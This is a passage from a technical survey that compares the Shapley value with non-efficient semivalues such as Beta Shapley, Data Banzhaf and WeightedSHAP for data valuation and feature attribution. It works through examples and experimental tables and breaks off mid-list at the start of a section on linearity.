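Kwon and Zou trace the Shapley value's equal weighting of all coalition sizes to efficiency and argue that it is a poor choice for training data, because adding one example to a large dataset changes accuracy very little. They replace the uniform distribution of t with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. In the notation used for semivalues above, the weight on each coalition of size s is

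wₙ(s) = B(s + β, n − s − 1 + α) / B(α, β), where B(a, b) = ∫₀¹ xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹ dx

The analyst chooses the positive numbers α and β. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, a larger α moves weight to small coalitions, and a larger β moves it to large ones. As β grows with α = 1, the scores approach leave-one-out. On average, a coalition contains a fraction β/(α + β) of the other points, so with 200 points the average coalition has about 100 points under the Shapley value and about 12 under Beta(16,1). All the weights are positive, so Beta Shapley satisfies single-game monotonicity, although Kwon and Zou do not list it as an axiom.

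Kwon and Zou's theoretical argument concerns the ratio of signal to noise. They fix one training point, treat the other n − 1 as random draws, and study the point's average marginal contribution to coalitions of j − 1 others. Their theorem gives the variance of this average as approximately j²ζ₁/n, where ζ₁ is the part of the variance in a single marginal contribution that comes from one other point. The average usually shrinks as j grows, so they expect the ratio to fall. The theorem does not prove this, because ζ₁ also depends on j and may shrink too. It also applies only when j grows more slowly than √n, while the supposed problem is with large coalitions. The evidence for large coalitions comes from simulations with 500 points, in which the ratio generally fell with coalition size for both regression and classification.

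A second experiment used several datasets of 200 points, with a random 10% of labels flipped. In small coalitions, the correctly labelled points contributed clearly more than the mislabelled ones. In coalitions of more than about 150 points, the 95% confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in every dataset, so averaging in contributions to coalitions this large adds noise without helping to identify the bad labels.

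Kwon and Zou then compared the scores on 15 datasets with a logistic regression classifier, repeating each test 50 times. To detect flipped labels, they split the scores into two clusters and flagged every point that scored below the lower cluster's centre. They measured detection by F1-score, which combines the share of flagged points that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled points that are flagged. Separately, they trained on a quarter of the data, giving points with higher scores a greater probability of being chosen.

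| Scores | Mean F1-score for detecting flipped labels | Mean accuracy when training on 25% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to one other point only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

Beta(16,1) or Beta(4,1) was best at detection on 11 of the 15 datasets, and Data Shapley on none. The advantage in the training test was less than one percentage point. Using only the smallest coalitions did not work best, because a model often learns nothing from so few examples. Beta(16,1) also found real labelling errors in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. On the three pairs of classes with the most errors, its F1-score was 0.307, compared with 0.273 for the method that originally found the errors.

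Data Shapley did slightly better than the others at one task, which was to delete points from the full dataset, lowest score first, while keeping accuracy as high as possible. Kwon and Zou explain that the deletions start from a large set, so contributions to large coalitions matter. The best weights therefore depend on how the analyst will use the scores, and the axioms do not account for this.

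### Data Banzhaf

Wang and Jia started from a different problem, the randomness of training. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which processes the examples in random batches, so training twice on the same data gives two different accuracies. They scored images from the CIFAR-10 collection in five runs that differed only in this randomness, then compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. Under leave-one-out and the Shapley value, fewer than 10% of the top-ranked images stayed top-ranked in every run, even when half the dataset counted as top-ranked.

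To explain the difference, they define a safety margin. Under any semivalue, the difference between the scores of points i and j is a weighted average of U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}) over all coalitions S that contain neither point. The weight on S is a(S) = w(|S|) + w(|S| + 1), and these weights add up to 1. The safety margin is the size of the smallest error in U that could reverse the order of a pair in which i is better than j by at least τ on average for every size of S. The size of an error is its Euclidean length, with U written as a list of 2ⁿ numbers.

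An error does the most damage when it falls on the coalitions with the largest weights. Apart from a constant factor that is the same for all semivalues, the safety margin is

τ / √(Σ a(S)²)

The sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal, as they are under the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia's main theorem is that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value.

| Number of points | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
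|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | τ | 1.4τ | 1.4τ |
| 10 | τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| 100 | τ | 70τ | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ τ |

The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with n, but so does the number of utilities that can contain errors. Independent errors of typical size σ in all 2ⁿ utilities have a combined length of about σ × 2ⁿᐟ². The Banzhaf margin grows only as fast as this length, and the Shapley margin fails to match that growth. The result also extends beyond the worst case, because equal weights minimise the variance of the difference between two scores, which is 2σ² Σ a(S)² when the errors are independent and have equal variance.

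More seriously, the theorem covers only pairs in which one point is better at every coalition size. In the example, batch 1 adds 3 more than batch 2 when each trains the model alone, but 2 less when each joins batch 3. The theorem does not apply to such pairs, and the choice of weights can decide which point ranks higher even if U contains no error.

The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. It equals the average utility of the coalitions that contain a point minus the average utility of those that do not. For batch 1, these averages are 7 and 3.25, so its Banzhaf value is 3.75. The same random sample of coalitions can therefore be used to estimate every point's value, which reduces the number of training runs by a factor of n compared with sampling separately for each point. Wang and Jia prove that the Shapley value cannot be written as such a difference, however the coalitions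 are sampled. The same method works for other weighted Banzhaf values if each point enters the sampled coalitions with probability t instead of 1/2.

Wang and Jia tested the scores on 13 datasets with neural networks. When the scores determined how often each example appeared in training, Data Banzhaf gave the highest accuracy on 11 datasets, including one tie with Data Shapley. Its lead over Data Shapley was at most 2.4 percentage points. The results for detecting flipped labels are more mixed. Wang and Jia describe Data Banzhaf as the best overall, and it came first on six datasets, but Data Shapley has the higher mean F1-score across all 13, 0.348 to 0.329. Data Shapley leads by a wide margin on two datasets, with 0.65 to 0.47 on a fraud dataset and 0.57 to 0.36 on one called Wind.

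Beta Shapley and Data Banzhaf both drop efficiency, but they weight coalitions very differently. With 200 points, the Banzhaf value puts about 95% of its weight on coalitions of 86 to 113 points and almost none on the small coalitions that Beta(16,1) emphasises. Kwon and Zou used a deterministic classifier and looked for the coalitions in which a bad label is easiest to see, while Wang and Jia looked for the weights that best average out the randomness of training. With other weighted Banzhaf values, an analyst can shift weight to smaller or larger coalitions by changing the parameter t. Li and colleagues cite experiments on these values by Weida Li and Yaoliang Yu (2023), along with experiments on Beta Shapley, as evidence that scores without efficiency often work better in practice.

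### Paying for data

The case against efficiency is weakest when the scores determine how to divide a fixed budget. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data and each client gets a score. The paper considers efficiency much more relevant there than in centralised data valuation, where the aim is only to find out which examples help. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) also keeps the Shapley value because of efficiency, although its method could calculate any other semivalue without further alignment runs.

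Rescaled Banzhaf values would also exhaust a budget, but they can reward a data owner for pretending to be several. Suppose two owners hold equivalent data, and either dataset alone gives the full utility of 1. Each owner has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one registers as two players, the three interchangeable players get 1/3 each, so that owner's total rises to 2/3. The Banzhaf value is 2-efficient, so the owner's two players get 1/4 each, and their total stays at 1/2. But the three Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the owner's total to 2/3 again.

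*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". It keeps efficiency and linearity, and adds an axiom to exclude such attacks. The only rule that satisfies all the axioms gives each group the sum of the Shapley values of its individual training examples, so the way owners divide themselves into groups doesn't change their total.

Efficiency alone does not make a payment scheme workable, however. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data of 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and one centre had a clearly negative score. If the scores were payments, that centre would owe money and the others would together receive more than the whole budget. The scheme would need a rule for negative scores, and replacing them with zero breaks efficiency.

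Not all payments come from a fixed budget. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) consider a broker who sells individual examples at listed prices. Because an example's Data Shapley value depends on the rest of the seller's dataset, which differs from the buyer's, they define the example's value as its average Data Shapley value over random datasets that contain it. These values satisfy efficiency only on average, so the values of the examples in a particular dataset need not add up to that dataset's utility.

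*DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023) uses semivalues, without requiring efficiency, to compensate data sources. People can withdraw their data under privacy law, and recalculating the scores after every withdrawal might require some of them to return money. *DeRDaVa* therefore scores the sources in advance for their contribution to model performance after the expected withdrawals. If two sources are interchangeable but one is certain to stay and the other has a 70% chance of staying, the certain one scores higher. The paper judges fairness by how sources compare with one another, so the scores don't have to add up to a particular total.

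Other researchers keep efficiency and give up a different axiom. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) relaxes symmetry instead.

### The choice of semivalue and utility function

Without efficiency, the axioms no longer determine a single rule. Kwon and Zou acknowledge this as a potential drawback and offer, as a partial remedy, the result that two semivalues with the same total in every game must be identical. This follows from the equations used earlier to derive the Shapley weights from efficiency, because the required totals determine the weight on the largest coalitions and each weight determines the next. An analyst who knew what the scores should add up to in every game would therefore have a unique semivalue. In practice, it is hard to see how an analyst would know these totals, unless they are set to U(N) − U(∅), which gives the Shapley value again.

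Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that the utility function leaves even more room for choice. They examine three decisions that often lack a clear justification.

A regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution when it is fitted to fewer than 100 records. An analyst could switch to another algorithm for coalitions this small or give them the same utility as the empty set. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default.

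The scale of the performance measure can change how Shapley values rank training data. Mean squared error and its square root, for example, always agree on which of two models is better, but they can give different Shapley values. Suppose that, in the running example, a model's usefulness grows with the square of the gain in accuracy. The eight utilities become 0, 36, 9, 4, 49, 36, 64 and 81, and the Shapley values become 29.67, 30.17 and 21.17, which moves batch 2 above batch 1. An owner who converts accuracy into money before calculating the scores may therefore get a different ranking, and so different payments, from one who converts the scores afterwards. Leave-one-out keeps the same order on any increasing scale, because it compares each model trained on n − 1 points with the one trained on all n.

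Diehl and Wilson measure a classifier by its true-positive rate minus p/(1 − p) times its false-positive rate. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the penalty on false positives from 1 to 1.5. By linearity, a group's total score changes linearly with this penalty, so a biased analyst can find the most favourable penalty by checking the two ends of the range.

Diehl and Wilson varied one decision at a time on three classification and two regression tasks. To test the treatment of small coalitions, they gave every coalition below a size threshold of up to 10% of the dataset the same utility as the empty set. They rescaled the Shapley values so that the average payment was 1. In a credit dataset, the choice of threshold could change the median person's payment by about 5, and some people's by as much as 15. Across all datasets and decisions, between 2% and 5% of the points could move into or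 out of the lowest-valued tenth, which an analyst might delete.

The payments that varied so much were Shapley values, which satisfy efficiency, so these results are not a reason to return to it. The Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than the Shapley rankings when the treatment of small coalitions changed, because the Banzhaf value gives those coalitions little weight. They were about as unstable when the other two decisions changed. Stability alone does not make a score useful, since leave-one-out ignores small coalitions altogether but was the worst method in Kwon and Zou's tests.

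Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, independently found the same sensitivity and proposed a way to measure it. They scored 100 training points from each of eight datasets twice, once with accuracy as the utility function and once with the model's F1-score. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

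| Dataset | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 2Dplanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, a point whose Shapley value ranks high when computed with accuracy tends to rank low when computed with F1-score, although both are ordinary measures of the same classifier. Banzhaf value rankings are much steadier on most of the datasets, but they are the least steady of the three on Pol.

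Tamine and colleagues use a method of measurement that relies on linearity. Let λ be the share of test examples that the model correctly predicts as positive, γ the share it predicts as positive, and π the share that are actually positive. Accuracy is 1 − π + 2λ − γ, and the F1-score is 2λ/(π + γ), which is roughly 2λ/π for small λ and γ. Both are approximately weighted sums of λ and γ, so a training point's score for either is approximately the same weighted sum of its scores for λ and γ. Each training point can therefore be plotted in a plane by its two scores, and each utility function corresponds to a direction along which the points are ranked. Tamine and colleagues calculate how far this direction must turn, on average, before a given number of pairs of points swap order in the ranking.

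The ranking is most stable when all the points lie on one line through the origin, and the Banzhaf value usually places them close to such a line. On the Titanic data, the scores for λ and γ were most closely aligned at intermediate coalition sizes, where the Banzhaf value has most of its weight. On the breast cancer data, they were well aligned at every size, and all three semivalues were stable. Once an analyst has the scores, the calculation requires no more training runs. Tamine and colleagues conclude that if a small turn would reorder many points, no semivalue ranking of that kind is a reliable guide to the dataset.

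## Dropping efficiency when explaining predictions, 2017 to 2026

Efficiency has a more concrete meaning in feature attribution than in data valuation, because the scores explain a single number, the model's prediction for one input. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and called the axiom "local accuracy". Researchers who drop the axiom argue that users often want to know how much each feature influences the prediction, and that influence is not a fixed amount to divide among the features.

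### Local accuracy

In SHAP, U(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. U(∅) is therefore the average prediction, U(N) is the prediction f(x) for the input in question, and efficiency becomes

f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + … + φₙ

where X is a random input. An explanation of a credit score could start from an average of 600 points, subtract 40 for a short credit history, add 15 for income and arrive at the applicant's actual score of 575. Every score is in the same units as the prediction, and no part of the gap remains unexplained. Other semivalues do not have this property.

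The size of the gap depends on which average a method uses. One of Merrick and Taly's models for the removals company recommends only men who lift well, and it outputs 1 for such a man. SHAP and KernelSHAP use the average output across the actual applicants, which is 0.5, so his scores add up to 0.5. QII treats sex and lifting ability as independent, which gives an average of 0.45 and scores that add up to 0.55. IME treats all combinations of the two as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.25 and scores that add up to 0.75. All four methods satisfy local accuracy, each for its own average.

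### The argument from voting power

The objection to efficiency for measures of influence comes partly from multicriteria decision aid, a field that builds models to rate options, such as cars, on several criteria. Analysts want to know how important each criterion is to the overall rating. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017) state in *Importance index for GAI models* that the efficiency axiom "has no justification" in this field.

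A year later, Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018) give their reasons for dropping efficiency in *An axiomatisation of the Banzhaf value and interaction index for multichoice games*. In a voting game, the relevant quantity is how often a voter is decisive, and they follow Banzhaf in counting each such case equally. When the players are criteria instead of voters, they interpret this voting power as a criterion's importance. They conclude that efficiency makes no sense in these two settings and that the Banzhaf value is "perhaps more relevant" there. They do not extend the claim to all games, and they accept that a lack of efficiency can look like a defect when players have a payoff to share.

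Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui (2019) make a more detailed case against efficiency in *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making*. In their models each criterion can take several levels, and efficiency would make the importance scores add up to the rating of the option with the highest level on every criterion. If higher is always better, that option is the best possible one, and they allow that each score might then be a percentage of the best rating. Their counterexample is an office worker's comfort, which depends on room temperature, lighting and the softness of the chair. Each is best at a middle level, so the option with the highest levels is a hot, glaring office with a chair that is too soft. Its rating is close to zero, so efficiency would force the importance scores to add up to almost zero.

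Signed scores can also cancel out in this example. If comfort rises by 5 points as the room warms from 16 to 22 degrees and falls by 5 points between 22 and 28, the changes add up to zero, although temperature affects comfort. Grabisch and colleagues therefore propose a second index that adds up the sizes of the changes, which would be 10 here.

This objection does not apply to SHAP, where a feature has only two levels, known and unknown. For their signed index, Grabisch and colleagues replace efficiency with a condition based on raising all criteria by one level at once. The scores must add up to the sum of the changes in the rating from every starting point where such a step is possible. With two levels, the only such step is from the empty set to the full set, so the condition becomes ordinary efficiency and their index becomes the Shapley value.

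Defining influence as an average does not always support using the Banzhaf value. Grabisch and colleagues recount an earlier result about two ways to rate options that satisfy each criterion to some degree between 0 and 1. In both, a criterion's influence is the average change in the rating when its degree goes from 0 to 1 and the other degrees are random.

- In the multilinear model, the rating is the expected utility of a random coalition that each criterion joins independently, with a probability equal to its degree. On average, each of the other criteria joins with probability 1/2, so the influence is the Banzhaf value.
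- In the Choquet integral, all criteria share one random threshold t between 0 and 1, and those with a degree of at least t join. For a given t, each of the others joins with probability 1 − t. Averaging over t gives the Shapley value.

Bian, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games*, apply the voting argument to machine learning. Their example is a classifier with three binary features, weighted 2, 1 and 1, that outputs 1 if the weighted total is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. U(S) is the output when the features in S equal 1 and the others equal 0, so U is 1 for {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, and 0 for all other coalitions. Feature 1 changes the output when it joins {2}, {3} or {2,3}. Features 2 and 3 each change it only when they join {1}. Bian and colleagues conclude that the scores should be in the ratio 3:1:1. The Banzhaf values (3/4, 1/4 and 1/4) are in this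 ratio, but the Shapley values (4/6, 1/6 and 1/6) are in the ratio 4:1:1. They attribute the mismatch to efficiency.

They write that efficiency makes no sense "for certain games" and that the right set of axioms depends on the situation.

Even for this game, the illustration does not single out efficiency as the problem. The ratio 3:1:1 comes from counting each coalition once, which is the Banzhaf weighting. If the features arrive one at a time, feature 1 changes the output in four of the six possible orders and each of the others in one, which gives the Shapley ratio of 4:1:1. Efficiency is also compatible with 3:1:1, since scores of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 add up to 1. These are the normalised Banzhaf values, which violate linearity. The example shows that equal weights for all coalitions, efficiency and linearity cannot all hold, so Bian and colleagues could have blamed any of the three.

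In practice, the Banzhaf and Shapley values often differ only slightly. Bian and colleagues used both to explain a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In one case, both values ranked capital loss and relationship status as the top two features, but the Banzhaf value ranked marital status third and the Shapley value ranked it fourth. They say there is no gold standard for deciding which ranking is better.

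### WeightedSHAP

One way to compare feature rankings without a gold standard is to test how quickly the top features reproduce the prediction. Kwon and Zou (2022) use this test in *WeightedSHAP*, which extends their work on Beta Shapley to features. They rank the features by the absolute value of their scores and reveal them one at a time. After each step, they measure the distance between the prediction f(x) and the expected prediction given the features revealed so far. The sum of these distances is the recovery error, and lower is better.

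Their simplest example has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear model such as f(x) = 1.5x₁ + x₂. They tried two models, each with correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 between the features. In all four cases, the Shapley value ranked the wrong feature first for some inputs, and the region of such inputs grew with the correlation. One such input, at a correlation of 0.6, is x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 2, where the prediction is 0.5.

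| Feature | Expected prediction if only this feature is known | Distance from 0.5 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −2.1 | 2.6 | −2.7 |
| x₂ | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Knowing x₁ gives the better estimate, but x₂ has the larger Shapley value. The two Shapley values add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

"Wrong" here means wrong as measured by the recovery error, which favours one semivalue, the leave-one-out score, when there are only two features. If only x₁ is known, the remaining distance is the absolute leave-one-out score of x₂, and vice versa, so it is always better to reveal the feature with the larger absolute score first. The Banzhaf value would lead to the same mistakes as the Shapley value, because the two are identical for two players. Giving up efficiency helps in this example only if the new weights favour large coalitions.

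Kwon and Zou found a similar pattern with 100 equally correlated features, of which only the first 20 affected the outcome directly. Leave-one-out had a lower recovery error than the Shapley value but was the hardest to estimate accurately. They had found the reverse for training data, where small coalitions were the most informative. They therefore looked for weights that balance the information in large coalitions against the error in estimating it.

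WeightedSHAP tries 13 sets of weights for each input. One counts only a feature's contribution to the empty coalition, one is leave-one-out, and the rest, including the Shapley weights, come from the Beta Shapley family. The method calculates the recovery error for each set and keeps the scores from the set with the lowest error. This extra step adds little computing time because all 13 sets use the same marginal contributions. On a fraud dataset, estimating these contributions took 20.7 seconds per input and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

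| Scores, with a correlation of 0.6 | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The low recovery error is partly guaranteed. The Shapley weights are among the 13 candidates, so WeightedSHAP can never do worse than the Shapley value on the measure it uses to choose. Tests on other measures are more informative. Kwon and Zou checked how accurately the outcome could be predicted from the top features alone, on datasets whose number of features they had tripled by adding artificial ones. On a dataset about aerofoil noise, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features. On the fraud data, it reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features (AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, and 1 is perfect). The Shapley ranking never reached either level.

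Kwon and Zou also show images of handwritten digits in which WeightedSHAP highlights the last stroke of a nine and SHAP does not. These images are weaker evidence because they chose cases where the two methods' recovery errors differed greatly.

WeightedSHAP is not linear, even though each candidate is a semivalue and therefore linear, because the weights it chooses depend on the game. Two loan applicants may receive scores based on different weights, so a larger score for income in one case need not mean that income mattered more there. The WeightedSHAP paper does not discuss this drawback.

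The best weights also depend on the test. Kwon and Zou note that no single method does best both when the most important features are added first and when they are removed first. They conclude that users should choose the measure that suits their purpose, and acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use.

### Banzhaf values for tree models

The Banzhaf value has a computational advantage for models built from decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests to a leaf, which contains the prediction. When a test uses an unknown feature, a common version of SHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. A leaf with prediction c adds to U(S) the product of c and one factor for each feature tested on the path to that leaf. For a known feature j, the factor is aⱼ, which is 1 if the input passes the leaf's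 tests on j and 0 if it does not. For an unknown feature j, the factor is rⱼ, the share of training examples that passed those tests.

Under the Banzhaf value, each of the other features is known with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, so its factor can be replaced by its average. The leaf's contribution to feature i's score is

c × (aᵢ − rᵢ) × Π (aⱼ + rⱼ)/2

where the product runs over the other features tested on the way. The Shapley value requires an average over every probability t:

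c × (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ Π (t aⱼ + (1 − t) rⱼ) dt

The product is now a polynomial in t, with more terms when the tree tests more features on the way to the leaf. Suppose a tree predicts 8 if an input passes three tests on different features, and 0 otherwise, and half the training examples pass each test. The average prediction is 1. For an input that passes all three tests, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 8 × 1/2 × (3/4)² = 2.25 and a Shapley value of 2.33. The Shapley values add up to 7, the difference between this prediction and the average, while the Banzhaf values add up to 6.75.

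Karczmarz and colleagues (2022) developed a fast algorithm of this kind in *Improved Feature Importance Computation for Tree Models Based on the Banzhaf Value*. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of leaves, whereas the Shapley algorithm they compared it with also slows down with the square of the tree's depth. Dropping efficiency by using Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values therefore saves time. On the datasets they tested, it also left the average importance scores nearly the same and made the values less sensitive to numerical error.

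### Negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, make a stronger claim, that efficiency can cause important features to receive scores that are too low. Their argument concerns the interaction between two players, which is the change in player i's marginal contribution to a coalition T when player j is also present:

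Iᵢⱼ(T) = U(T ∪ {i, j}) − U(T ∪ {i}) − U(T ∪ {j}) + U(T)

They prove that a player's Shapley value equals its contribution to the empty coalition plus a weighted sum of its interactions. In the running example, player 1 contributes 6 to the empty coalition. Its interactions are all negative and their weighted sum is −2.33, so its Shapley value is 3.67.

A game is convex if no interaction is negative. Players in a convex game gain more from joining larger coalitions, so it is natural for all of them to cooperate and share the total. The games defined by deep learning models are generally not convex. A feature may add less when another is present, because the two carry the same information or because the output is already near its maximum. Chang and colleagues see no good reason to require efficiency in these games.

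Their main example has eight players, each either present (1) or absent (0):

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

They expect player 8, which can produce 7, to score higher than player 4, which can produce 4. But player 8's Shapley value is only 2.5, compared with 3.25 for player 4, because players 5, 6 and 7 can almost replace player 8.

Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), sums a player's contribution to the empty coalition and the player's positive interactions, with the same weights as before, and ignores the negative interactions. API equals the Shapley value in a convex game. The example above has no positive interactions, so each player's score is what it can produce alone. The table compares API with several semivalues for the same function.

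| Rule | Player 4 | Player 8 | Total for all eight players |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 4 | 7 | 32 |
| Beta(4,1) | 3.57 | 4.43 | 20 |
| Shapley | 3.25 | 2.5 | 11 |
| Banzhaf | 3.13 | 1.75 | 7.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The comparison suggests efficiency is not the main cause of player 8's low score. The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are not efficient either, yet they rank player 8 even further below player 4. Player 8 comes first only under rules that emphasise small coalitions. Whether it should come first depends on the question, because player 8 can produce more alone, but removing it from the full set lowers the output by only 1, while removing player 4 lowers it by 3.

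API is not linear either. Every game is the difference between two convex games, so a linear rule that equals the Shapley value in all convex games must equal it in every game. API equals it in all convex games but not in every game. Its totals can be far from the output, as with the 32 points for an output of 11. In the running example, API gives 6, 4.33 and 3.33, which total 13.67 instead of 9. Chang and colleagues warn that ignoring every negative interaction could misrepresent a feature's influence when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

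They tested API on two image classifiers and a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For a negative review, the Shapley value highlighted only the words "hardly be", while API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". On images, API's scores were concentrated on features such as a red panda's eyes and nose, while the Shapley scores were more scattered. API's explanations were on average 30% less complex than those of the other methods, by a measure of how many features an explanation needs.

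The numerical tests of accuracy were less one-sided. Chang and colleagues measured the classifier's output after adding the 30% of image patches with the highest scores, and again after removing the 30% with the lowest. KernelSHAP, which satisfies efficiency, sometimes did better than API. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used gradients to approximate the interactions, which reduces the number of model evaluations.

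### The case for keeping efficiency

When the scores add up to the prediction, the user can read them as a full account of it. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, consider this the main appeal of SHAP. They doubt that most of Shapley's axioms are relevant to explaining models, but make an exception for efficiency because it connects the scores to the quantity the user wants to explain. They recommend that an analyst first choose that quantity, then a utility function for which U(N) equals it, and finally any efficient rule that suits the purpose.

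They describe two families of such rules. One is Weber's family of random-order rules, in which some orders of arrival can be more likely than others. If the players in the running example are features and feature 1 is a cause of feature 2, an analyst might allow only the three orders in which 1 comes before 2. The scores become 5.33, 2.33 and 1.33, which still add up to 9. The other family lets the analyst divide the weight on each unanimity game unequally. For example, features 2 and 3 produce 3 points only together. If feature 2 receives all 3 points, its score rises from 3.17 to 4.67, and feature 3's score falls from 2.17 to 0.67. Both changes give up symmetry and keep efficiency.

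A different rule can also correct some of the Shapley value's odd results without changing the total. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide the variance of the predictions of the model f(X) = X₁ + X₂ among X₁, X₂ and a third feature, X₃, which the model doesn't use but which is correlated with X₁. With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the unused feature is assigned 16% of the variance. Proportional marginal effects, an efficient rule from 2024, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

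However, a correct total does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, whose features have mean 0 and variance 1. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the prediction is 5 and the average prediction is 0.5. The usual conditional utility function gives Shapley values of 0.75 and 3.75, which add up to the difference of 4.5. Another utility function, which they regard as more faithful to the model's formula, gives each feature its own term plus half of the product. The values are then 2 and 3, which add up to the full prediction of 5. Both explanations are efficient for the quantity they divide, which is why Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the choice of utility function more important than the choice of rule.

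*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) keeps efficiency and needs much less computation than exact SHAP. It averages each feature's contribution when added to the empty coalition and its contribution when added to all the other features. It then divides the difference between the total and the sum of these averages equally among the features for which at least one of the two contributions is not zero. In the running example, the averages are 3.5, 3 and 2, which sum to 0.5 less than the total. Dividing this 0.5 equally adds about 0.17 to each average and gives exactly the Shapley values.

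The method needs at most 2n + 2 values of U. With 20 features, that is 42 instead of about a million. Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC equals SHAP whenever the game has no interactions among three or more features. They also tested it on California house prices, adding artificial features for a total of up to 512, and report that it often came closer to exact SHAP than widely used sampling methods did. Because exact SHAP was the benchmark, these tests support ESENSC as an approximation but are little evidence of whether efficiency is the right requirement.

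ESENSC satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but not linearity, because the set of features that share the missing amount changes from game to game. It can also give zero to a feature that matters only in coalitions of intermediate size. In the three-voter majority game, every player matters only in such coalitions, so the rule is undefined.

Hiraki and colleagues also give an example of efficient scores that are clearly misleading. Feature 1 alone lowers a prediction by 3, feature 2 alone raises it by 2, and together they raise it by 1. A rule that divides the total in proportion to the separate effects gives feature 1 a score of 3 and feature 2 a score of −2. The scores add up to 1, as efficiency requires, but both have the wrong sign. The Shapley values are −2 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2.

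An analyst therefore has to compare rules on more than their totals. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, describes the choice of index as an understudied problem. One option it covers is the Owen value, which applies the Shapley value first between predefined groups of features and then within each group. The table applies several rules to the classifier with weights 2, 1 and 1. All of these rules satisfy the null player axiom.

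| Rule | Efficiency | Linearity | Symmetry | Scores of features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Owen, with 2 and 3 as a group | Yes | Yes | Not across groups | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Random orders that start with feature 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | Yes | No | Yes | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| ESENSC | Yes | No | Yes | 1, 0, 0 |
| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
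| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 1, 0, 0 |
| API | No | No | Yes | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Under the first five rules, the features' shares always add up to the full output of 1, but feature 1's share ranges from 0 to 1. Efficiency is a reasonable requirement for a user who wants an itemised account of a prediction, but the account also depends on the other axioms and on U. A user who only wants to find the most influential features has no direct use for the total, and the choice of which coalitions to count matters more.

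## The argument from a single fixed utility function

Linearity is harder to test than efficiency. The scores for one game either add up to U(N) − U(∅) or they do not, but linearity concerns how the scores in one game relate to the scores in others. This suggests a simple argument against it:

1. Linearity and strong monotonicity constrain scores only across two or more games.
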